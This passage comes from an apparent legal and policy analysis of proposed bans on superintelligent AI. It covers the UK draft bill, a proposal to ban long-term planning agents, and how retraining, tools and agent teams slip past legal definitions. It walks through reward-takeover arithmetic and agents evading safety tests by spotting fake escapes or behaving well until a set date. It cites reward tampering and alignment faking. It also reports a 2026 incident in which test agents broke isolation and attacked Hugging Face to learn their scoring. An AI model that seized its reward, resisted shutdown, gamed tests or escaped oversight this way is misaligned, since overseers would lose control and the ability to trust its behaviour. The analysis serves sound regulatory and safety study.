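This could happen with almost every new leading model. Narayan reports AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a model released a year after its predecessor could handle tasks more than five times as long. Most experts would probably call that increase material, even if the developer had worked only on general ability. The bill would then be much wider than a ban on AI that can defeat the army. Supporters of a broad ban may welcome that, since they want companies to stop making general models more dangerous.

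### Material improvement before the regulations

The law would come into force three months after royal assent, but the draft sets no deadline for most of the regulations it needs. An ability counts as a precursor skill only if regulations specify it, so there might be none at first. Prosecutors could still use the general offences in section 7, but they would have to prove, without the help of the presumption, that the developer's work was designed to lead to superintelligence or created a substantial risk of it.

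If the Home Secretary then listed the four skills but had not yet issued the precautions, the presumption would start to apply, and a court would have to decide what "material improvement" means. Section 13 defines the term by whether an expert would consider the change a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. But that definition applies only "for the purposes of this section", and the serious offences are in sections 7 and 8. A judge might borrow it anyway or use the ordinary meaning of the words.

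Neither choice gives a clear line. If a model's score on 100 hacking tasks rises from 40 to 46, experts might disagree about whether the change is meaningful or due to chance. Regulations could set a threshold, but under the draft it would be only evidence, not conclusive proof. British judges cannot strike down a vague Act of Parliament, as American judges can with a vague statute, but they could declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal laws to be clear.

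The published draft also contains faulty cross-references. Section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection covers when the Home Secretary must review the evidence for the precautions. The offence of ignoring the precautions is in section 13(9), so the draft, read literally, sets no penalty for it. Section 18 applies the life sentence to an offence under section 14(1), but section 14 has no numbered subsections.

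Two cross-references in section 6 are off by one subsection. One of these errors could let the Home Secretary add accelerants under the ordinary procedure for regulations, without the parliamentary approval vote that the drafters apparently intended.

These mistakes would be easy to fix in committee. If they survived, judges could probably correct them. The House of Lords held in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000) that courts may repair an obvious drafting error when they are sure what Parliament meant, though it warned that courts might hesitate to do so in a penal statute.

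### What ministers and peers think of the definition

The government objects to the ban itself, which it says is not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was exploring narrower action on national security risks. Narayan treats the summer's incidents mainly as security failures that existing controls and good monitoring would almost certainly have prevented.

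Ministers also rejected the kill switch, because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The same objection applies to Sobel's bill, which does not cover work done wholly abroad. He answers that Britain should start with a law at home and use it to push for a treaty.

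Ministers have been cautious about defining superintelligence. In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the definition was a matter of "ongoing debate", as Westminster Brief records. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

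On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This principle is closer to section 3 than to a comparison with human intelligence. But a criminal court applying it would have to decide which systems violate it, which a government can avoid when it only supports the principle.

Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, prefers a definition based on human ability. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), he recommends Google DeepMind's scale, which has five levels and starts with AI comparable to an unskilled person. Testers could apply such a scale without guessing how well the army would defend itself, but they would again have to choose which people to compare the AI with, and on which tasks.

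Another peer in the January debate cited the 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, arguing that Baroness Warnock's committee set a global standard long before science made the forbidden work possible (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). The limit is a good precedent for legislating early. It is a weaker one for section 3, because a laboratory can count an embryo's age in days but has no similar way to measure danger to the state.

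### The six systems under the UK draft

| System | Superintelligence under section 3 | Precursors |
|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | No | Probably none |
| B, the question-answerer | Unclear | Probably skills, if users only have to follow its instructions |
| C, the tool-using agent | Unclear, but more likely than B | Very probably skills |
| D, the retrained open model | Probably not | Skills, if the new training improves them |
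| E, the agent team | Unclear | More likely than D to have the skills |
| F, the verified grid controller | Controller no, planning model unclear | Planning model's work may be automated AI research |

The independence test probably excludes System A from the British draft, because a person would have to direct the important steps in designing a biological weapon. The American bill might still cover System A for helping somebody design one.

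System C shows another strength of the draft, which attributes precursor skills to AI systems and not just to trained models. A company that added a scaffold to System B could therefore be liable for the improvement even though it did no training. The second firm in System D could also be liable for its reinforcement learning, however little compute it used. The firm could not rule this out before training, but the self-reporting scheme might protect it if it had taken the required precautions.

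Section 5 considers only the involvement of a "natural person", so orders from another agent do not count as human control. It would therefore not help the owner of System E to argue that each agent has one narrow job and takes its orders from the others. The court would still have to accept that the team of agents is one AI system. That is plausible, because the draft's broad definition covers a system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

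Under the same definition, System F's controller would not legally be AI if the developers had specified its behaviour completely. If it can adapt within limits that the proof guarantees, it probably would be AI, and the general planning model that designed it may have been doing automated AI research. The laboratory could then face the same penalties as a company that let AI design a more powerful general agent, unless a person had specified or approved the aims, designs and methods before each important stage. Neither the sealed laboratory nor the proof would be a defence.

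## The proposal to ban long-term planning agents by how they are trained

The American and British bills depend largely on what a finished AI system can do. An earlier proposal would instead ban some agents based on their training method, which developers choose before training starts. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should stop developers from building highly capable "long-term planning agents". The authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

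### The definition and the ban

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm that produces plans and is designed to favour whichever it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its reward over a long period. The proposal's lead author, Michael Cohen, discussed this definition in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group.

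The ban would cover only agents capable of escaping human control. A program that plans a warehouse's stock for the coming year might meet the definition of a long-term planning agent, but it would stay legal because it lacks that capability.

Regulators could not safely test whether a finished agent can escape, so they would list the abilities it would need and estimate the resources and training methods required to produce them. The proposal would prohibit developers from using that many resources to train a long-term planner. Cohen suggested training compute as a crude measure of resources but would not commit to a number. He said the limit might be 10^20-something FLOP, or perhaps 10^30-something.

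The article also proposes mandatory reporting and controls on the resources needed to build such agents. Cohen would relax the ban if researchers learned how to make these agents safe.

This proposal's compute limit is narrower than the one in MIRI's treaty because it applies only to systems trained in a particular way. A developer could train a weather model of any size, for example.

### How a longer horizon changes the best plan

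Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each day of honest work. It could instead spend 10 days earning nothing while it takes control of the scoring software, then give itself 10 points a day. Over a horizon of H days, where H is more than 10, honest work earns H points and the takeover earns 10 × (H − 10).

| Days that count | Honest work | Takeover that always succeeds | Takeover with a 1 in 5 chance, on average |
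|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 200 | 40 |
| 365 | 365 | 3,550 | 710 |

The reward for honest work is the same in every row. With a one-week horizon, training favours honest work. Beyond about 11 days, it favours a takeover that is certain to succeed. Beyond 20 days, it favours a takeover even if the chance of success is only one in five and a failed attempt earns nothing.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training a bear cub by giving it fish. The cub does tricks to get the fish, but once it is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

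### Why a safety test might prove little

The case for acting before anybody builds the agent has five steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent will be very good at getting reward.
2. People can withhold reward or switch the agent off, so the surest way to keep reward high for a long time is to take away their power to interfere.
3. An agent that is able to do this probably will.
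4. A test that offers the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous. A test that offers a fake chance is uninformative if the agent can tell that it is fake.
5. Regulators therefore cannot rely on tests to show that such an agent is safe, and the law has to stop developers from building it.

The press summary of *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested* (2024) notes that testing was the prevailing approach to AI regulation. Cohen expects tricking agents with simulated escapes to work for a while. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that the method catches dangerous agents, but that evidence would not apply to the first agent that recognised the trick.

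An agent might not even need to recognise a test to pass it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) points out that it could behave harmlessly until a set date, by which time its developer would have released it.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

The first three steps are mostly theoretical and draw on a 2022 paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper assumes that an agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can, that the agent cannot rule out getting high reward by interfering with the reward signal, and that a successful takeover is possible. Cohen's profile on the website of LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, describes the result as "subject to several assumptions".

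The fourth step has gained the most support since 2024, because researchers have found that models often recognise when they are being tested. Some evidence also supports the behaviour that the first three steps predict. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models tampered with their own reward or pretended to share their developers' aims, though researchers designed some of the experiments to encourage this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment.

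Cohen and his co-authors did not think any AI system in 2024 was capable enough to be an existential danger, and said it was very hard to predict when one would be. Agents have since become far more capable.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because an agent trained with reward does not necessarily learn to seek reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This result is not reassuring, because the agent had learned a goal nobody intended, but it makes it less certain than the theory suggests that training with reward would lead to takeover.

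Tests revealed much of this deception, so testing today's models still appears worthwhile, even if Cohen is right that such tests will stop working for more advanced agents.

### Models that start by predicting text

Developers first train leading models to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to teach them to complete long tasks. In the 2024 interview, Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid". He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones, and that their strength came from imitating human writing.

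That description probably no longer fits the best agents, because their developers reward them for finishing tasks that take many steps. Such training favours plans that lead to a finished task, so the definition seems to cover agents trained this way if the tasks are long enough. A court could look at what the training rewarded, even though the company might object that it designed the model to write software, not to make plans.

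It would be tempting to exempt models that stay close to their text-predicting origins. During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise a model for departing from the original "base" model. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all possible outputs of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the new model's probability of producing an output and q is the base model's. If the new model always does something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations, the divergence is about 10. A limit of 20 would allow the new model to always do something that the base model does once in 485 million conversations.

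*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested these limits on Mixtral, an open-weight model. The model played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive. With a limit of 20, it learned to say nothing, because the student then stayed silent too, and silence counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward every time. Another AI model compared the conversations and preferred the original model's 89% of the time.

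Switching to silence used up much of the allowance, but staying silent used almost none of it. The same paper proves a more general result for an idealised predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor still assigns a small probability to simple behaviour that no human would choose, and reinforcement learning can exploit that probability. Adding human data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

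The experiment used conversations of only 256 tokens, and its result, a silent teacher, was not catastrophic. But the result is still a good reason not to exempt a model just because reinforcement learning was a small part of its training or changed it only a little.

### Where a long horizon begins

The definition gives no number of days, and choosing one would be difficult. *Agent Design Space*, part of an AI textbook on artint.info, distinguishes a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead from one with an "indefinite" horizon, like a traveller who does not know how long a journey will take and makes no plans beyond arriving. A developer who trains a coding agent to work until it finishes a task may likewise not know beforehand how many days the horizon will be.

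Lawmakers would also have to choose between counting clock time and counting, as METR does, the time a person would need to do the same work.

A fixed limit on the planning horizon would become less protective as agents got faster. In the example above, a takeover takes 10 days and becomes worthwhile for the agent after 11. If a faster agent needed only a hundredth of the time, the takeover would become worthwhile in less than three hours. A ban on horizons above a week would then still allow agents that plan far enough ahead to benefit from a takeover.

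Cohen's proposed design, Boxed Myopic AI, relies on more than a short horizon. An agent talks to a person in a sealed room and is trained to maximize only the reward from the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so events outside cannot increase the agent's reward. Cohen thinks people could build this, but admits that it would be inconvenient for many businesses. A legal test based on this idea could include what an agent can affect before its reward is final, as well as how long that takes.

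Long-term planning can also come from training on short tasks. A developer could end each training session after one action and have a second model score the action by its likely results a month later. The horizon would formally be a single step, but the trained model would learn to choose actions that serve a month-long plan. The definition would need to count the scoring model's horizon too.

### The exemption for imitating people

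Cohen would let developers build pure imitators of humans, however capable. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an AI that did so would be an extremely poor imitation of a human.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that a dangerous planner could arise inside an imitator. In the best known, a hidden planner imitates people perfectly during training so that developers will leave it alone, then pursues its own goal after release. They reply that such a planner would only approve the imitator's output during training, which they consider a trivial task, so training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They concede that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends partly on the design of the network.

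Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, are more worried about imitation. They argue that an AI with ordinary human flaws could be very dangerous if it communicated much faster than people and ran many copies of itself at once. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about what one imitated person would do, so it does not fully answer this concern.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitating the people in the training data from predicting people who might exist in other circumstances. A model asked to predict a brilliant future scientist might produce work better than that of anyone in its training data. Cohen also accepts that an imitator may have hidden abilities that further training could unlock, so a legal imitator could need little more training to become an illegal agent.

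The exemption would have to specify whom a model may imitate. A company could train a long-term planner abroad, record its work and train a second model at home to copy the recordings. The second model would have learned purely by imitation, but the argument about humans would not apply to it.

### Scientist AI

A fair objection is that the ban would stop some harmless and useful agents. Cohen agrees, but says researchers cannot yet draw a tight boundary and should not wait until they can. Bengio and colleagues propose getting many of the same benefits from AI that is not an agent.

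They describe agency as having three parts: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. They argue that most of the risk of losing control comes from AI systems that have all three. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only answer questions with probabilities.

One part of Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts that a drug is toxic, the system should report a substantial chance of toxicity instead of picking one theory. It could help scientists choose experiments, check an agent's proposed actions, and block any that were too likely to cause harm.

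A ban on long-term planners would permit Scientist AI at any size, because Scientist AI doesn't choose plans to achieve a goal. MIRI's treaty would ban training a large version unless it was exempted. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer with more compute, because its training has a single correct solution and more compute should bring the model closer to that solution.

Researchers had tried the plan's main methods only on small, specialised problems when it was published in February 2025. The authors warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions, but say laws will also be necessary.

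### Checking how a developer trained a model

The criterion gives developers better notice than a capability test, because they choose the reward and the length of the training tasks. Outsiders would find it harder to check than compute, because a model's parameters do not reveal how it was trained. Inspectors would have to examine the training code and confirm that the developer had used it. That is feasible under a national law, but under a treaty, states would have to show rivals some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

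### The six systems under the ban

| System | Long-term planner by training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, the protein model | No | Legal |
| B, the question-answerer | Only if its training included long tasks | Legal if it only learned to predict human text, otherwise probably banned |
| C, the tool-using agent | Same as B | Same as B |
| D, the retrained open model | Yes, because of the second firm's work | Banned if regulators set the resource limit low enough |
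| E, the agent team | Same as D | Same as D |
| F, the verified grid controller | Controller perhaps, planning model probably | Controller legal, planning model probably banned |

Systems B and C share one training history, so a test based only on training treats them alike. If B's developer trained it only to predict human text, both are exempt, even though C pursues goals for a week at a time. If the developer also used reinforcement learning on long tasks, both are probably illegal, even though B has no tools. The controls on resources could partly address C's exemption in the first case if regulators treated B as an ingredient for a planning agent and required its owner to report what people built with it.

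System D's second firm would know before starting that it was training a long-term planner, which it could not learn from the EU's or California's threshold. It would still need to know the resource limit and whether the original 8×10^24 FLOP counted towards that limit.

System E consists of 1,000 cooperating copies of System D and requires no further training, so the ban would treat them the same as a single copy. If D is below the resource limit, E is legal too, even if the agents together could do what the limit was meant to prevent.

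System F's controller may plan ahead, but it is too limited to escape anyone's control. Keeping the general planning model in the sealed laboratory would not make it legal, because the offence is building it. The laboratory might comply by replacing that model with something like Scientist AI, which would estimate how well each possible controller would work and leave the engineers to choose one.

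## Retrained, equipped and combined systems

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking tasks to test its models' capabilities. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, wrote after six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

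About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. No human told them to attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored their answers, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

A prosecutor applying a ban would have to identify the "system" that had broken it, which could be a model, a single agent or the group. Two models were involved, and neither needed further training to take part. Each agent had its own task and did only a small part of the work. Nobody designed the group, and its membership kept changing over five days.

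The system that attacked Hugging Face is probably best described as the whole group of agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents divided the work and pooled their computing power, which took them "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". Wijk and colleagues agree that the group reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

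The investigators had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that its analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI also found that the agents often got in each other's way.

Whether a ban applies to models, agents or groups of agents, a lawful component can become a prohibited system after its developer has passed every check. Somebody can give a model tools and memory, train it further, or link it to other agents. Agents can also link themselves together, as they did in July.

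### Adding tools and memory

Better software can greatly improve a model's results without changing its parameters, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that agents' results on complex searches improved by 39% when they were given a memory for their notes and software that removed out-of-date material from the text they were working on. Removing the old material produced a 29% improvement by itself.

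Yang, Jimenez and colleagues found a much larger effect in *SWE-agent* (2024), where they asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix real faults in open-source software. When the model received some relevant files and had to answer in one go, it fixed 1.3% of the faults. With tools for searching, editing and running the code, it fixed 12.5%.

These gains are too uneven for a law to use a standard allowance, such as treating any model with tools as if it had been trained with three times the compute. They also depend on where people use the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version, with a newer model, better tools and a second agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

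Laws based on training compute miss this kind of change. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) counts compute used for "other material modifications" towards the threshold, but connecting a web browser to a model uses almost none.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the stricter bill that the governor vetoed, dealt with tools directly. It counted giving a model tools or data as a "post-training modification", and a copy of a covered model combined with other software as a "derivative". System C would have been a derivative of System B. Before training System B, the developer would have had to explain how it would test for the risks of such changes.

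Memory can also change an agent's behaviour without anybody modifying the agent. If System C is tested on Monday, by Friday it may be acting on notes made since the test. EU law requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", but it is unclear when gradual adaptation becomes one. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

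### Retraining somebody else's model

A firm that further trains another company's model may become legally responsible for the result. Under the EU guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the firm uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, and its duties then cover only its own changes. The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses.

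The limit for System D is a third of the original 8×10^24 FLOP, or about 2.7×10^24. The second firm added 2×10^23 FLOP, which is 2.5% of the original, so it could have added 13 times as much before reaching the limit.

The result changes if the firm does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the limit is then a third of 10^23 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10^25 FLOP for one with systemic risk. System D's original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, so the lower limit would apply, and the second firm would exceed it six times over.

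A firm that builds on another developer's model might not know the model's history. The Commission exempts developers of openly licensed models without systemic risk from giving documentation to companies that build on them. These developers still have to publish a summary of their training data, which might be enough for an estimate. Two firms could therefore do identical work on the same model and have different duties because one found out more about its history.

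A relative limit also allows the largest changes to the largest models. A third of System B's training compute is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, so another firm could add more than 16 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold without exceeding the relative limit. The Commission could still decide that the firm had become a provider, because the guidelines are not binding and the underlying question is whether the modification makes a significant difference.

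System D also stays outside California's SB 53, which adds all the training together. The law also has a gap above its threshold, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power a person "has used, or intends to use".

Suppose System B's developer released its parameters, and another firm used 2×10^23 FLOP to train the system to work alone for weeks. The new model would be a frontier model, since its total compute would exceed 10^26 FLOP. But the firm itself would have used only a tiny part of that compute, so on the most natural reading it would not be a frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a report on the changes.

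SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A firm created a new covered model if it fine-tuned an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The existing model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. System D would meet none of these conditions. Its second firm would spend only about $280,000 if chips cost $2 an hour and run at 40% of top speed.

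| Rule | Limit on the added training | The second firm in System D |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline | A third of the original, here 2.7×10^24 FLOP | Not a provider |
| EU guideline, if the original compute is unknown | 3.3×10^22 FLOP | Provider, for its own changes |
| SB 53 | No separate limit | Outside, because the total is below 10^26 |
| SB 1047 | 3×10^25 operations and $10 million | Outside |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Illegal |

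An early version of SB 1047 might have covered System D. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) explains that that version covered smaller models if people could reasonably expect them to match the larger ones on common benchmarks. But the second firm would have had to predict its model's scores before training it.

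A low limit on added compute could also apply to models with narrow uses. A hospital might use 2×10^23 FLOP to teach a model to read scans, and a rule based only on compute would treat this the same as training an agent. Cohen and colleagues propose looking at how developers train a model, which would separate these two cases better.

### A thousand narrow agents

Agents that are each too limited to meet a definition can meet it together. Suppose a law bans AI systems that, in most of ten fields, can complete projects that would take a skilled person more than 40 hours. The owner of System E gives each of its agents one kind of job in one field, never longer than two hours. Each agent is legal when tested alone in that role.

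A project of 1,600 hours can be divided into 800 of these jobs. If each agent succeeds 90% of the time and nobody checks the work, the chance that all 800 jobs succeed is 0.9^800, which is practically zero. If other agents check each result and allow up to five attempts, the chance that a job fails all five times is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, and the chance that the whole project succeeds is about 99%.

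That calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the checks never miss a mistake and that failures are independent. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The calculation still shows why testing a single agent reveals little about a team, whose success depends on how well its members catch each other's errors.

A court could reply that every agent in System E is a copy of System D, and that telling a general model to do one job does not make it narrow. This argument works if the definition covers what the model could do under other instructions. It would not work for 1,000 models each trained for a different job and unable to do anything else.

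Some evidence suggests that teams of agents outperform single agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's own test of research tasks. Teams also used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, so much of the benefit may come from using more compute. A limit on inference compute would therefore restrict some of what a team can do, but it would also restrict a company serving a million harmless customers.

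The EU's voluntary code for models with systemic risk includes collusion with other AI systems among the things developers should consider, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. System D is below the threshold for those models, so its developer would have no reason to follow the code unless the Commission designated the system as having systemic risk.

### Counting linked systems together

The most direct answer to System E is to count linked agents as one system. SB 1047 did this for hardware by defining a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. If machine 1 has a fast connection to machine 2, and machine 2 has one to machine 3, all three belong to the cluster, even if machines 1 and 3 are not directly connected.

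Agents need much less than 100 gigabits per second to exchange short messages, so a similar rule for agents would have to count slow connections too. Such a rule would be far too broad. A travel company's booking agent may send messages to an airline's agent, which sends messages to a bank's. If every connection counted, all three agents would belong to one system, and following further connections would soon add most of the internet to it.

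Requiring the agents to have a common owner or operator would solve most of that problem. The definition would still cover System E and the July attack, because OpenAI ran all the agents. Requiring a common goal as well would be a mistake, because OpenAI gave the July agents different tasks, and they developed a shared aim only after they began to communicate.

A rule based on common control would still treat some harmless groups as one system, such as 1,000 separate customer-service agents that share a bank's database. The rule would also miss a project whose owners each ran a few agents and let them cooperate. Both problems matter most for open-weight models, because thousands of strangers can run copies of the same one. A loose network of volunteers would fall outside the rule if each owner were counted separately, but counting all the copies together would make the publisher answerable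 for computers it cannot monitor.

If linking agents were a crime regardless of intention, a company could break the law through a security failure even if it had tried to keep its agents apart, as OpenAI had. It would be fairer to require developers to isolate and monitor their agents, and to reserve criminal penalties for those who link them deliberately or ignore an obvious risk.

### Changes that are easy to make

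Aguirre's tiers and the first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill both close the gap between System B and System C by covering what people can "easily" turn a system into. The early version of SB 1047 went further. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that version counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model.

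Deciding how much work counts as easy is difficult. A law might set an allowance of 1% of the original training compute. For System D's original model, that is 8×10^22 FLOP, less than half of what the second firm used, so the original would be legal. With an allowance of 5%, or 4×10^23 FLOP, the original might be illegal even if its publisher had only wanted to help translators.

With any fixed allowance, the ban would also cover more models over time. If the compute needed for the second firm's training halved every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models in general, it would fall to the 1% allowance in about 11 months. The original model would then become illegal without having changed. Its developer could withdraw it if it had kept the model on its own computers, but not if it had released the weights.

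So this remedy suits closed models much better than open ones. A drafter could limit the unfairness by judging each model on the methods known at its release. That would protect the developer but leave the model available to anyone who later learned a better method.

### Anti-circumvention clauses

A legislature can also ban arrangements meant to avoid the law. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to prevent the report. A similar clause could forbid a firm from dividing one large training run into 21 small ones.

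California's SB 1047 defined a "person" to include a group of people acting in concert, so several firms could not have shared a project and claimed that each had done too little to count. An early version of the bill also required courts to disregard a company structure designed to unreasonably avoid liability.

These clauses close gaps the drafters didn't foresee, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. But they depend on motive, and engineers often have good reasons to divide work among agents. Giving each agent one job and few permissions, for example, is ordinary security practice. A clause that treated any division of work as suspicious would discourage a design that makes agents safer.

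In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that defendants who split bank deposits to avoid a report knew that doing so was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the defendant meant to avoid the report. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would find it very hard to prove such an intention.

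An anti-circumvention clause would not cover the July attack, because nobody at OpenAI had arranged it. It also usually would not apply to open-weight models. The publisher of System D's original model was not trying to evade any rule, and the second firm may have chosen the cheapest way to build a good agent.

### Duties on whoever makes the change

Another approach makes whoever adds the tools, training or links responsible for the result. It works especially well for open-weight models, because the publisher may never learn who has altered its model. The UK draft bill does this by holding a company liable for adding a scaffold.

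EU law does something similar for AI systems, as distinct from models. Under an amended rule described by Gardhouse and colleagues, a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider has to help by sharing documents, known failures and some technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. Many companies will presumably specify this.

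That rule depends on a change of purpose. Osmond and Jego describe a company that takes an open-weight model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. This greatly changes what the model can do, but may not change its purpose. They argue that the AI Act doesn't make clear who is responsible for the resulting behaviour.

SB 1047 would have put much of the responsibility on the original developer by barring it from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would cause critical harm. Critics feared that this would end the release of powerful open-weight models. SB 53, by the same senator, relies more on disclosure. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream.

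If the law holds only the person who changes a model responsible, it will cover many people who know very little about the model. For example, a student who connects a model to a web browser makes it more autonomous, but did not train it, cannot test it thoroughly and may not know what it can do. A ban would need a minimum size or a knowledge requirement to exclude such people, and either would also exclude some small groups with dangerous aims.

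The rule also assumes that a person makes the change. In July, agents linked themselves to other agents. OpenAI believes this behaviour began when models it had trained to cooperate on some tasks started cooperating on others. A law could treat the company operating the agents as having linked them, but it would then be regulating control over the agents rather than the act of changing them.

### Regulating the company

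Entity-based regulation, Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, would avoid many of these questions. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, examining how the whole business manages risk as well as particular products.

A covered company would have the same duties whether it retrained a model, gave it tools or ran it alongside other models. After the July attack, a regulator could have examined how OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents without first deciding how to classify the system. SB 53 already partly takes this approach. It counts affiliates' revenue, so a large developer would not fall below the $500 million revenue threshold by moving a project into a subsidiary.

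Rules that apply only to companies with large AI budgets can miss systems built by smaller ones. If the threshold were $1 billion a year in AI research spending, the second firm in System D, which spent $280,000 on training, would fall far below it. Even System E might be exempt, because renting 8,000 chips at $2 an hour costs about $140 million a year. The introduction to SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that further laws may then be necessary.

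A spending trigger would also cover a drug company that spent $1 billion on protein models. That is acceptable if the company only has to file a safety plan, but it would be absurd to stop its work. For open-weight models, the rule could cover a large publisher's decision to release a model, but it would not cover the small firms that later retrain it.

Entity-based regulation is therefore a good way to supervise the companies most likely to be the first to build general agents, but a ban would still need to describe the forbidden agent or group of agents in terms that also apply to small companies.

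### Systems C, D and E under each remedy

| Remedy | C, the tool-using agent | D, the retrained open model | E, the agent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting linked systems together | No effect | No effect | Counts as one system if one owner controls the agents |
| Covering easy changes | Covered before anyone adds the scaffold | Depends on how much retraining is "easy" | Covered if linking agents is an easy change |
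| Anti-circumvention clause | Only with proof of motive | Only with proof of motive | Only with proof of motive |
| Duties on whoever makes the change | Falls on whoever adds the scaffold | Falls on the second firm | Falls on whoever links the agents |
| Regulating the company | Only if the company is large | Probably no effect | Perhaps no effect |

Duties on whoever makes the change cover all three systems, so they are probably the best starting point for a ban. Counting an owner's agents together would stop the owner from avoiding those duties by splitting the work among them. System D would still be the hardest to police. Its second firm needs only a downloaded file and about 140,000 hours of chip time, or about 12 days on 500 rented chips. An inspector looking for very large training runs would have no reason to notice this.

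## Exempting systems that carry a proof of safety

A ban could exempt any system whose developer can prove mathematically that it meets an approved safety requirement. Such a proof can cover every case that a mathematical model allows, not only the cases somebody has tested.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

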